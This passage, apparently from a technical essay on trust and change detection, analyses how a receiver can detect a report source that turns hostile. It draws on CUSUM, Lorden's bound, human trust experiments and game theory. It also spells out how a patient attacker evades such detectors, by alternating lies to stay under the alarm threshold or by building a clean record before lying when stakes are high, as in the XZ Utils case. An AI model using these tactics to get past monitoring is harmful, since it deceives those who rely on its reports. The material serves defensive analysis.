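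In the warehouse case, with fifty honest reports and a learned precision of 9, this method would react very differently to large and small lies. A four-metre lie is almost impossible under the fifty-report record, so it would move nearly all the probability to runs that began within the last few reports. The receiver would in effect discard the record after a single lie, whereas the plain Gamma rule needed four such lies before it rated the source below a stranger. A half-metre lie is about 1.3 times as likely under the old record as under a fresh start, so it is slight evidence that nothing has changed.

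The method assumes that a source's behaviour after a change is independent of its behaviour before, so the receiver discards the source's earlier record when it detects a change, whether that record was good or bad. If a liar goes back to reporting accurately for long enough, the receiver concludes that a new run has begun and leaves the lies out of its estimate.

### A counter that gives no credit for the past

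A receiver that only needs to know when to stop trusting a source can use the cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM), a much simpler method that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The receiver keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each report it adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises an alarm if it has reached a threshold.

Suppose honest sources err 10% of the time and a defector's reports are false 90% of the time. Each false report then adds ln 9 to the total and each accurate one subtracts the same amount, so the receiver can count up and down by one instead. If it raises the alarm at three, an honest source triggers a false alarm once in 1,020 reports on average, while a defector triggers the alarm after an average of 3.6. Raising the threshold to four makes false alarms nine times rarer and delays detection by only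 about 1.2 reports.

Because the total never goes below zero, an attacker who sends fifty thousand accurate reports before defecting gains no more protection than one who sends five. The reset has much the same effect as the hazard rate's ceiling on trust, and the two methods are closely related. Dividing the hazard-rate receiver's odds by h, and then letting h shrink towards zero, gives the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) cites a comparison in which CUSUM detected early changes faster and Shiryaev–Roberts detected late ones faster. A patient attacker defects late, which slightly favours Shiryaev–Roberts.

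### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, asked how quickly any rule could detect a change while keeping false alarms rare. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain, he judged each rule by its longest average delay across all possible times of change and all possible sequences of observations before the change. This worst-case criterion suits the problem of a patient attacker because it covers the most favourable record the attacker could build.

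The answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different a defector's reports look from an honest source's. It is the average log-likelihood ratio per report after the defection. If an honest source has an error rate of p and a defector has an error rate of q, the divergence is

D = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

If γ is the average number of reports between false alarms, the shortest possible delay is approximately

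ln γ / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the result to text from language models. The paper's intuition is that, to limit false alarms to one per γ observations, a detector must gather ln γ nats of evidence before raising an alarm, and each observation after the change supplies D nats on average. The paper estimates a divergence of 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of a word) between sound and hallucinated text. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, even an ideal detector would need about 1.3 tokens to detect the change.

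Lorden proved that CUSUM achieves the shortest delay in the limit of very rare false alarms. George Moustakides showed in 1986 that it is optimal by Lorden's criterion at every false-alarm level, provided the receiver sets the threshold to match. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) shows that a threshold of ln γ always guarantees at least γ reports between false alarms. This rule is cautious, since for γ = 1,000 it would require a threshold of four in the counting example, where three is enough.

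### Why rare lies do more damage

The third column below shows the delays given by Lorden's formula for one false alarm per 1,000 reports and honest sources that err 10% of the time. Extra false reports are those beyond the 10% an honest source would send. The last two columns come from an exact calculation for simple counters, each designed for the defector it faces and tuned to about the same false-alarm rate.

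| Error rate after defection | Divergence (nats per report) | Delay, by formula | Extra false reports, by formula | Delay, exact | Extra false reports, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 156 | 16 | 63 | 6 |

A source that lies less often does less harm per report, but it takes so much longer to detect that it does more harm in total. When its error rate is only slightly above normal, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the excess. Halving the excess therefore makes the detection delay about four times as long and doubles the number of extra false reports.

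The formula exaggerates this effect. It is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and one per 1,000 reports is not rare enough when the lies are hard to spot. By the exact figures, the occasional liar sends about twice as many extra false reports as the blatant one, while the formula gives five times as many. Lying even less often would gain it little more. At an error rate of 15%, the formula gives 28 extra false reports, but a closer approximation gives about seven. The receiver drops even honest sources after 1,000 reports on average, which limits how long an attacker can continue.

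Making false alarms rarer lengthens every detection delay by the same proportion. By the formula, going from one false alarm per 1,000 reports to one per million doubles each delay, which adds four reports against the blatant liar and 156 against the occasional one. The more sources a receiver monitors, the rarer false alarms must be for each source. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* points out that the false alarm rate applies to each step, so a long document has many chances to trigger one. Similarly, a receiver that monitors 100 sources at one false alarm per 1,000 reports will wrongly drop a source about every ten rounds. To reduce this to one per 1,000 rounds, it needs γ = 100,000, which makes each delay two thirds longer.

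### What the receiver has to know

These delays apply to a receiver that finds out promptly and correctly whether each report was true and knows how often honest sources err. If an honest source errs 20% of the time instead of 10%, the counter with a threshold of three raises a false alarm after 135 reports on average instead of 1,020. A receiver facing a new kind of source may have no good estimate of this rate. *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses the usual problem for such cases. The designer first chooses an acceptable detection delay for a given kind of change and then makes false alarms as rare as possible. For the warehouse, the designer would first decide how many lies the robot can tolerate and then work out how often it will distrust honest sources.

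The receiver must also decide which lies to look for. The counter that catches a blatant liar in 3.6 reports takes 135 to catch an occasional liar, whose error rate is 20%. The counter designed for the occasional liar adds six for each false report, subtracts one for each accurate report and raises the alarm at 31. It catches the occasional liar in 63 reports but takes almost seven to catch the blatant one. Lorden, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe his approach, had the rule estimate both the new error rate and the time of the change from the data. This achieves the same delay in the limit for a range of error rates, though it takes more computation and still requires enough evidence to tell the new rate from the old.

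The easiest assumption for an attacker to break is that reports are independent and a defector's error rate stays constant. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the same limiting delay for Lorden's worst case and for a milder measure that averages over earlier observations, but both describe a single change to a fixed new pattern. A defector that lies at random half the time triggers the simple counter after an average of 12 reports. If it alternates lies with accurate reports, the count moves between zero and one and never reaches three. It can keep this up indefinitely, with half of its reports false, as long as every report it intends to be accurate is accurate. A receiver that expected this alternation could detect it easily, but its counter would have to account for the order of the reports.

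## Does trust fall faster than it recovers?

A receiver that stops trusting a source must decide how much good behaviour it needs to see before it listens again. Slow recovery discards accurate reports if the source was honest and the alarm was false, but quick recovery lets a source that did defect lie again. Research on people seems to offer a model, because it often finds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, called this the asymmetry principle.

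The principle can mean any of three things:

- One bad act lowers trust by more than one good act would raise it from the same starting point.
- Trust takes more good acts to restore than it took bad acts to destroy.
- Trust never returns to its old level, however many good acts follow.

The hazard-rate receiver in the last section fits only the first of these descriptions. Once it trusts a source, a false report lowers its trust far more than another accurate report raises it, but two accurate reports are enough to undo the effect of two false ones.

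### Lopsided learning without a bias

Even an unbiased learner can react more strongly to bad acts than to good ones, though people who do so may be biased. The Beta counter, for example, gives accurate and false reports equal weight. If its two counts add up to n and it expects an accuracy of p, an accurate report raises its estimate by (1 − p)/(n + 1) and a false one lowers it by p/(n + 1). The fall is p/(1 − p) times as large as the rise. A receiver that trusts a source already expects the next report to be accurate, so an accurate report changes its estimate little and a false one changes it much more.

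| Accurate reports so far | Rise after one more accurate report (percentage points) | Fall after a lie (percentage points) | Accurate reports needed to undo the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 7.1 | 11 |
| 50 | 0.036 | 1.9 | 51 |
| 200 | 0.0024 | 0.49 | 201 |

The counter's estimate also recovers more slowly than it first rose. After fifty accurate reports and one lie, it is back where it was after about twenty-five accurate reports. It first climbed from that level to its peak in about twenty-five more reports, but after the lie the same climb takes fifty-one, because the lie stays in the record and new accurate reports have to dilute it. The Gamma rule behaves similarly. In the earlier example, a two-metre lie undid the gain from thirty-five honest reports, and the source would need about 106 more honest reports to regain it.

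A longer record makes the response more lopsided but the fall itself smaller. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, describe a debate among risk researchers over whether trust is vulnerable or enduring. For the Beta counter, it is both. After 200 accurate reports, one lie changes the expected accuracy 201 times as much as another accurate report would, but lowers it by only half a percentage point.

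This explanation could be tested against a general sensitivity to bad acts. If it is right, accurate and false reports should change the receiver's trust equally when the receiver expects an accuracy of one half, and accurate reports should change it more when the receiver expects less.

A false report can also be stronger evidence than an accurate one, whatever the receiver expected. Psychologists call this diagnosticity, and it arises because bad people often behave well while good people rarely behave badly. Suppose a good source sends false reports 2% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. A false report multiplies the odds that the source is bad by 20, while an accurate one divides them by only 1.6, so it takes about six accurate reports to offset one false one.

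If a bad source can choose to report accurately while it rebuilds its record, accurate reports don't lower the odds that a source is bad. A receiver facing such a source could rationally refuse ever to trust it again.

### News events, advice and drones

Slovic found that bad news about nuclear energy affected people's self-reported trust much more than good news did. Poortinga and Pidgeon found the same pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. These findings support the claim about single acts, but they don't establish a bias, because a story about a concealed accident may reveal more about how a company operates than a story about a year without accidents. Surveys about news events also can't show how long trust takes to recover.

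*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, about the nuclear power industry and the food supply, which found evidence that both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered. The paper notes that the asymmetry may have limits if established trust persists despite new information.

Advice is closer to the reports that a receiver has to weight. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People quickly formed views of advisers' reputations and revised them asymmetrically. Yaniv and Kleinberger concluded that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. A Beta counter would also produce this result, since a good reputation has more room to fall than to rise.

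Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, shows how researchers measure that weight. Thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, then revised each estimate after seeing another student's. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

This is the same quantity as the warehouse robot's learning rate. The robot gave a stranger's report a weight of one half, but the students gave advice an average weight of 0.27. Yaniv also found that people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimate. Doing this would partly protect a receiver from a four-metre lie. The students never saw the right answers and had a different adviser for each question, so they couldn't learn any adviser's record.

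The best evidence that people give failures more weight than successes comes from research on trust in machines. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, analysed data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The threat detector was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

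Guo and Yang modelled these ratings with a version of Beta counting in which a success adds one amount to the first count and a failure adds a different amount to the second. For most participants, the best-fitting amount was larger for failures. In one illustration, a success adds 20 and a failure adds 50. If both counts start at 50, so that trust is one half, a success raises trust by 8 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 17.

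Surprise therefore can't explain the whole asymmetry in these data. Diagnosticity might explain the rest, if participants thought that even a poor detector would usually be right. Participants may also have been rating the drones' value to the mission rather than their accuracy, since Guo and Yang define trust as a person's attitude that the drones will help achieve the mission's goals. A missed threat could hurt the mission more than a correct detection helps it.

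The model predicted trust ratings with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. But it didn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang call some participants "oscillators", because their trust swung widely, and others "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low throughout. The model also assumes that a machine's reliability never changes, so it can't be used to predict how people would respond if a good detector suddenly became bad.

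### When withdrawal hides the evidence

Distrust can also last because it stops the receiver from learning more about the source. Suppose a receiver with no prior information meets a source that is right 80% of the time. The receiver estimates the source's accuracy by Beta counting and stops consulting it when the estimate falls below one half, which happens as soon as false reports outnumber accurate ones. If the receiver learns nothing more about the source after that, it will permanently abandon a quarter of such sources, most of them after the first report.

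A receiver that overrates a bad source keeps consulting it, sees more false reports and lowers its estimate. Unwarranted distrust lasts longer than unwarranted trust, even though each update is unbiased, because only the trusting receiver keeps collecting evidence.

The other party can sometimes break the deadlock. In a repeated trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the sum grows, and the trustee decides how to divide it. An investor who feels cheated can send less, giving the trustee less chance to show fairness. According to an NEJM summary for clinicians, trustees often "coax" such investors by returning more in the next round.

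*The Rupture and Repair of Cooperation in Borderline Personality Disorder* (King-Casas, Sharp and colleagues, 2008) reports that 55 people with the disorder, which makes relationships unstable, were less able to repair cooperation after it broke down when they played as trustee in a trust game. Recovery in this game therefore depends on what the trustee does as well as on how the investor learns. A source of reports could also try to restore trust, for example by sending a report that the receiver can easily check.

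A receiver may also learn less without withdrawing completely. In a theoretical model by Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), one expert advises a series of people, who each decide how much effort to put into carrying out the advice. Their effort depends on the expert's reputation and affects how much the outcome reveals about the expert. For example, if people put little effort into advice from someone they distrust, even good advice may fail, so a failure is weak evidence about the expert.

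### Recovery after deception

In the most direct experiment on recovery, participants learned what their partner would have done even when they refused to trust him, so withdrawal can't explain the results. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people play seven rounds of a trust game. In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

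The partner was fictitious and followed a script. He returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9, an equal share, in each of the other five. Half the participants also received a message from him before each of the first two rounds, falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, different groups received a promise of fair treatment, an apology, both or neither.

Among participants who received neither, trust recovered well if they had not been deceived. Schweitzer and colleagues fitted a recovery curve to their choices, and its projected earnings imply that these participants would pass the money about 89% of the time in the long run, compared with about 52% for those who had also received the false messages.

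The measurable harm from deception appeared during the recovery. In round 3, straight after the betrayals, deception made no difference to how often participants passed the money, perhaps because two rounds without any return had already left trust low in both groups. In round 4, deceived participants passed it 15 percentage points less often than the other group, and the gap grew to 30 points in round 5 and 36 in round 6.

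Since both groups saw the same sequence of returns, a rule that counts only good and bad returns would predict the same recovery in both. Diagnosticity explains the difference better. A partner who has made false promises to get money may also share fairly to get more, so his later fairness is weaker evidence of honesty. Although the partner had shared fairly in every round since the third, participants also passed less often in the final round, which the researchers had announced in advance. This suggests that some saw his good behaviour as a tactic he would drop once he had nothing more to gain.

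Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, but they are extrapolating from a short recovery period. Participants had seen only three fair returns before choosing in round 6, and the researchers treated round 7 separately because it was the last. The experiment shows that deception slows recovery, but trust might have fully recovered after a longer run of fair returns.

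Promises helped mainly at the start. Without earlier deception, a promise raised the rate of passing in round 3 by 58 percentage points. After deception, this benefit was 51 points smaller, so the promise had almost no effect. Among participants who hadn't been deceived, those who had received no promise had nearly caught up by round 6. The apology did not significantly affect recovery. It included no offer of compensation, and Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a different apology might have worked better.

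The experiment can't show whether trust falls faster than it recovers, because the partner betrayed participants before building any trust. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a theory that betrayals do more damage in established relationships. In the Beta counter, by contrast, a betrayal lowers expected accuracy less when the record is longer.

### Good first impressions and uncertain bad ones

Two sets of experiments cast doubt on the idea that people quickly abandon a trusted source and stay suspicious afterwards. In the experiment reported in *First Impressions Matter*, people more often followed financial advisers who gave good advice before bad. That paper came after a working paper by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2013), *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*.

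A Beta counter would ignore the order of good and bad advice, and a receiver that expects sources to change would worry more about an adviser whose bad advice was recent. These participants worried less about such an adviser, which helps a trust-building attacker. The paper also shows that an adviser can manipulate clients' opinions through the quality of the advice and the difficulty and order of the topics. For example, an adviser could begin with easy topics, where clients can recognise good advice, and leave the bad advice for topics they don't understand.

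In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*, Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) studied how firmly people hold their opinions of others. Participants predicted the choices of two agents, who repeatedly decided whether to give a stranger painful electric shocks in exchange for money. The "bad" agent required £0.43 per shock and the "good" agent £2.40. After every third choice, participants rated how nasty or nice the agent was.

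The researchers fitted a learning model with a parameter, ω, that sets how fast a person's beliefs about an agent can change. It plays much the same role as the tonic rate in the adviser studies described earlier. In the first experiment, with 38 participants, ω was 0.43 higher for the bad agent on a logarithmic scale. A difference of half a unit corresponds to a change of about a fifth in the average variance of a person's beliefs. Participants also reported feeling less certain about the bad agent. Siegel and colleagues found the same pattern in 163 new participants, and in another 135 for whom the agents' choices were noisier.

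An ideal Bayesian learner would show almost no such gap, because the researchers matched how much information the two agents' choices provided. Surprise doesn't seem to explain the gap either. A separate group predicted how most people would behave, and their average prediction did not differ significantly from the midpoint between the good and bad agents. Participants saw every choice, so withdrawal played no part. The gap is therefore a real departure from ideal learning, but it should make a bad reputation easier to repair. Siegel and colleagues suggest that it could help people forgive those they have misjudged.

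*Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive* (Todorov, 2018), a comment on the study, explains how this can coexist with harsh first judgements. People often condemn someone after a single immoral act, but they hold that bad opinion less firmly than they would hold a good one. One bad act can therefore have a large effect that need not be permanent.

People may also revise their opinion of a source more readily if they think it has been dishonest than if they think it is incompetent. In another experiment, 111 people predicted how well a skilled and an unskilled basketball player would score, while 109 predicted the choices of the good and bad agents. Beliefs about the bad agent were again more changeable than those about the good one, but beliefs about the two players were equally changeable.

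None of these agents changed character during the experiment, so Siegel and colleagues measured how easily beliefs could change but did not observe trust recovering after a betrayal. If people revise bad impressions more readily than good ones, a defector could exploit this by behaving well for a while and then lying again. Researchers who study reputation systems call this an on-off attack.

### What an artificial receiver should copy

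Human behaviour is a poor guide to how an artificial receiver should update its estimates, partly because people's choices reflect more than their beliefs about accuracy. Someone might withhold money from a partner to punish him, for example. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that fairness, reciprocity and altruism can influence such choices, although in their experiment the choices closely followed participants' trust ratings. An artificial receiver locating a crate needs only to estimate how accurate the next report will be.

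Few of the experiments involved a partner who could respond to the participant's trust. In the repeated trust game, trustees could respond, and some coaxed a wary investor back. The adviser game of Diaconescu and colleagues is closer to an attack, because real advisers could choose when to start misleading the player. A rule that works well for people using a faulty drone may work badly against a source that studies the rule.

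People who stop relying on a source often stop learning whether its reports are accurate. A robot can give a source's reports no weight and still compare them with what it later finds. This removes the effect of withdrawal, though the robot must still receive and check some messages. It doesn't work if the robot can learn the truth only by acting on the report, for example by driving to a place it would otherwise never visit. The robot would then have to take an occasional risk to find out whether its distrust is still justified.

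Copying the human asymmetry into the estimate itself would make a receiver permanently inaccurate. In Guo and Yang's model, if a source has a constant reliability of r, trust eventually settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

where w_s is the amount that a success adds and w_f the amount that a failure adds. With the illustrative values of 20 and 50, the receiver would settle on a trust of 0.78 for a source that is right 90% of the time. For a source that is right 70% of the time, it would settle on 0.48. If it read that number as a probability, it would treat a useful report as slight evidence for the wrong bay.

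A designer can make a receiver cautious by raising the accuracy it requires before relying on a source, without changing how it estimates that accuracy. Suppose the receiver loses nine times as much by acting on a false report as it gains by acting on an accurate one. It should then rely on a source only if it expects an accuracy of at least 90%. With ordinary Beta counting, a new source qualifies after eight accurate reports. If it sends two more and then lies once, its expected accuracy drops to 85% and the receiver stops relying on it. The source then needs seven more accurate reports to qualify again, so trust falls faster than it recovers even though the receiver counts accurate and false reports equally. Making penalties larger than rewards would slow the recovery further, but that would have to be justified by how attackers behave and how much harm their lies do.

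## When a strategic source chooses to defect

A volatility prior includes an assumption about how sources go bad, namely that they do so at random. Game theory gives reasons to doubt this assumption for a source that plans its betrayal. The argument against volatility priors has two premises and a conclusion:

- A volatility prior treats a change in the source as a random event, unrelated to how much the receiver trusts the source or how much is at stake.
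- A hostile source chooses its moment, and it chooses one when trust and stakes are high.
- The true hazard rate is therefore highest where the record looks best, which is where the receiver feels safest.

### Priors that ignore trust and stakes

The claim about randomness follows from the definition of a constant hazard rate. A receiver that assumes a rate of 1% expects the same chance of defection whether the next report is about a box of screws or a tank of fuel. A receiver that learns volatility from the source's past reports least expects a change after a long accurate run, which is when a patient attacker is ready to defect.

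Shah and Pashea's simulated agent expects a trusting partner to become less likely to turn hostile as the agent invests more, but a partner waiting for a large investment would become more likely to turn hostile.

Bayesian updating doesn't require any of these choices. For example, a designer could make the hazard rate rise with the stake. The premise therefore describes the priors that researchers have mostly used, and designing a better prior requires a theory of when hostile sources defect.

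### The enemy's reason to tell the truth

The classic theory is Sobel's (1985) *A Theory of Credibility*, in which a receiver repeatedly takes advice from a source whose motives it doesn't know. The source may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. A false message is as easy to send as a true one, so the source can show its reliability only through what it does. Sobel found that the source benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and that at some point it may benefit from exploiting that reputation. *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on repeated persuasion, notes that even an enemy may tell the truth to look like a friend.

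A game with only two reports shows how the stakes determine when a source defects. Suppose a crate is equally likely to be in the left or the right bay, and the receiver has no sensor of its own. The source is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the receiver loses. The receiver starts out 90% sure that the source is a friend. After each report, it assigns a probability to each bay and then learns where the crate is. Its loss is the stake multiplied by the square of the probability it gave to the wrong bay.

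An enemy has no reputation to protect at the last report, so it lies. A receiver that is still 90% sure of the source then loses 0.81 times the stake. If the enemy has already exposed itself, the receiver ignores it, assigns 50% to each bay and loses only 0.25 times the stake. Staying hidden is therefore worth 0.56 times the last stake to the enemy, which compares this with what it could gain by lying immediately.

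| Last stake compared with the first | What the enemy does at the first report |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.07 times as large | Lies |
| Between 1.07 and 1.79 times as large | Chooses at random between truth and a lie |
| More than 1.79 times as large | Tells the truth |

When the last stake is twice the first, friends and enemies both tell the truth at the first report, so the receiver learns nothing about which it is facing. The chance of a lie is 10% at the second report, whereas a constant hazard rate would spread that risk evenly across both reports.

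*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes Bénabou and Laroque's version of Sobel's game, in which the adviser's own information is imperfect. The bad adviser again alternates between building its reputation and exploiting it. Imperfect information should make this adviser harder to detect, as it did in the adviser game of Diaconescu and colleagues.

### Saving a lie for a high stake

Most attackers don't know when their last chance will come. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied this problem for governments. A government can surprise an opponent with a double agent, a cracked code or a sudden break with routine, but using such a resource risks revealing it. Axelrod models the government as a rational actor and works out when it should take that risk and when it should save the resource for a more important event.

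The same reasoning applies to a source with a good record. Suppose that one report in ten has a stake of 20 and the rest have a stake of 1, and that the source learns each stake only when the report is due. A successful lie earns the stake and ends the source's credibility. If d is the chance that the relationship survives until the next report, a source that waits for a high stake can expect to earn

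2d / (1 − 0.9d)

When d is above about 0.35, this is more than 1, the gain from lying immediately about a low stake. Even an attacker that expects to lose its position within a few reports should stay honest about low stakes.

A source needs more patience to wait for rarer high-stake reports. Suppose one report in a thousand has a stake of 1,000, replacing one of the low-stake reports. Then a source with at least a 95.4% chance of surviving from each report to the next should also tell the truth when the stake is 20.

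Axelrod also warns that real leaders, unlike rational ones, may be overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large, and that better technology for observing opponents may increase the potential for deception. A receiver could make the same error by treating many accurate low-stakes reports as evidence about high-stakes ones.

The case that attackers wait for high trust is weaker. When a receiver uses a hazard rate, its trust has a ceiling, and a source gains almost no more trust after about three accurate reports. From then on, the source's only reason to wait is that the stakes may rise. But trust and stakes often rise together, because people give trusted sources more important work.

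Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, show why two parties might plan for this. In their model, the receiver is the party whose trustworthiness is in doubt, because it may use the sender's information in a way the sender dislikes. If the possible conflict is large, the best arrangement for both starts with small stakes and raises them over time, which gives a biased receiver a reason to behave well early on. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster later ones grow. The roles are reversed in the warehouse, so the result carries over only by analogy. But in any relationship that starts small, most of the value comes at the end, after a long clean record.

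The best-known case of such a build-up is the attack on XZ Utils, a free file-compression toolkit that many Linux systems include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful contributions to the project, which one volunteer maintained. Other accounts pressed the volunteer to accept help, and Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to publish new versions. In early 2024, after more than two years of mostly ordinary work, Jia Tan released versions containing a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why some logins had become slightly slower. The early contributions were worth little to an attacker compared with the access they led to, as the theory would predict. Freund's evidence came from outside the public record of contributions, which also can't prove that Jia Tan planned the betrayal from the start, since the account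 could have changed hands.

### Accuracy by count and by value

If a source lies only when the stakes are high, counting how often it was right can badly mislead the receiver. Suppose a source sends 100 reports, 90 with a stake of 1 and 10 with a stake of 20, and lies only in the ten high-stake reports. It is 90% accurate by count. Weighted by stake, it is 31% accurate, because its accurate reports account for 90 of the total stake of 290.

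A receiver could therefore weight each report by its stake when it updates the Beta counts. Suppose the 90 low-stake reports come first, and the receiver's own sensor again favours the correct bay by 4 to 1. With ordinary counting, each of the ten lies outweighs the sensor, and the receiver loses 200. With stake weighting, the first lie adds 20 instead of 1 to the second count, so only the first two lies outweigh the sensor and the receiver loses 40.

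Weighting a source's accuracy by the stakes of each report helps only after the first lie. Just before that lie, the source is 100% accurate with or without the weighting, so the receiver gets no warning of an attacker that needs to succeed only once.

Stake weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a few reports dominate it. By the usual formula for effective sample size, these 100 reports carry about as much information as 21 reports of equal weight. An honest source that makes its one mistake on a high-stake report would look much less reliable than it is.

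The receiver could instead keep a separate record for high-stakes reports. A new source would then have to be right in four of them before the receiver would believe it over the sensor. If one report in ten is high-stakes, that would take about forty reports, during which the receiver would make little use of an honest source's most valuable advice.

All these methods depend on the receiver knowing the stakes, which Wang and colleagues left out of their measure of harm. An attacker may know of consequences that the receiver doesn't, such as what else will happen if the robot goes to the wrong bay.

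### Is a clean record the most dangerous kind?

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example in which the argument's conclusion holds. It adapts the example from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), which showed how a little uncertainty about a player's payoffs can create reputations in a repeated game.

A board fills a post in each of five periods. A safe candidate always gives the board a benefit of 0.5. A more capable candidate gives it a benefit of 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows another. There is a one-third chance that he shares the board's preference. Otherwise he prefers the other policy, but he values the post enough to hide this for a while. If there were only one period, the board would choose the safe candidate.

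Salonen and Wiberg describe a five-period equilibrium in which the board appoints the capable candidate for the first four periods. He follows the board's policy for the first three, whatever his true preference. A candidate who disagrees with the board abandons its policy half the time in the fourth period and always in the fifth. The table compares the actual chance of good behaviour with the estimate of a Beta counter that has seen only good behaviour so far.

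| Period | Beta counter's estimate | Actual chance of good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% |

The counter's estimate rises throughout, while the actual chance falls at the end. A board that understands the game still believes after three periods that the chance the candidate shares its preference is one third, because both kinds of candidate behave identically in those periods. That belief rises to one half only if he also behaves well in the fourth.

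The danger depends on how many opportunities the source has left, though, not on the length of its record. If the game lasted fifty periods, the same candidate would follow the board's policy for the first forty-eight. After three periods of good behaviour, a betrayal could come next in the short game but not for another forty-five periods in the long one. A receiver that simply raised its hazard rate as the record grew, without knowing how many opportunities remained, would distrust honest sources and still not know when an attacker would strike.

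The board also gains from the candidate's pretence. Its expected benefit over the five periods is about 4.2, compared with 2.5 from always choosing the safe candidate. An attacker that must stay useful for a long time can be worth employing if its betrayal harms the board for no more than one period. If the last period mattered a hundred times as much as the others, the board would have far less reason to welcome the pretence, and the candidate would have more reason to delay its betrayal.

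A strategic source also has a reason to choose at random when to defect. If the receiver knew exactly when the source would turn, it would stop listening just before, and the source would do better to turn earlier. *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan, 2001; journal version 2006) applies similar reasoning to governments that may be trustworthy or opportunistic, and whose type can change without the public seeing it. In the model, governments betray public trust erratically and the public regains its trust only gradually, two patterns that Phelan associates with less developed countries.

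The hidden changes of type help explain the gradual recovery. Right after a betrayal, people know that the government is opportunistic. Suppose an opportunistic government has a 5% chance per period of being replaced by a trustworthy one, and that it imitates a trustworthy government until then. Good behaviour then provides no evidence, and trust grows only because a change becomes more likely to have happened as time passes. If we ignore changes in the other direction, people would be 40% sure after ten periods that the government is trustworthy, and would need fourteen periods to pass 50%. The hazard-rate receiver, by contrast, recovered its trust after two accurate reports because it assumed that defectors nearly always lie.

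Volatility priors are partly justified when a source deliberately defects at random. To a receiver that can't see the source's calculations, such a defection looks like a chance event, which a hazard rate can reasonably represent. The rate would still have to rise with the stakes and with the source's temptation to exploit the trust it has built.

### A malicious expert that watches its own weight

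A source can also exploit a receiver repeatedly if it knows how the receiver updates its weights. *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a forecaster with two experts. One is honest and right with a fixed probability μ. The other is malicious, knows every outcome in advance and tries to maximise the forecaster's losses. The forecaster takes a weighted average of their predictions. After each round, it multiplies the weight of any expert that was wrong by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

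*Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020), an earlier study of this model, considers offline attackers, which fix their whole sequence of truths and lies in advance, and online attackers, which decide each time whether to lie after seeing everything that has happened so far. Offline attackers can't raise the forecaster's long-run average loss above 1 − μ, its loss from following the honest expert alone.

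Online attackers can, and Bayraktar and colleagues prove it with a simple strategy. The malicious expert lies when its weight is at some level ρ. If the honest expert was right, the malicious expert's weight drops to a lower level, g. There it tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which returns its weight to ρ, and then it lies again. The long-run average loss is

1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − g)

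Suppose the honest expert is right 90% of the time and the forecaster halves the weight of an expert that errs. A lie then cuts the malicious expert's share of the total weight from a half to a third. It ends up lying in only one round out of ten, but the average loss rises from 0.10 to 0.115. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can push the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.19 here. The extra loss comes entirely from timing the lies according to the malicious expert's weight, which supports the premise that trust affects when an attacker should lie.

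The forecaster can defend itself by reducing its weight adjustments in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds so far. The gap between ρ and g then shrinks towards zero, and the average loss returns to 1 − μ in the long run. The extra loss, compared with following the honest expert, is provably at most about 38 over 1,000 rounds (0.038 per round) and 373 over 100,000 (0.004 per round).

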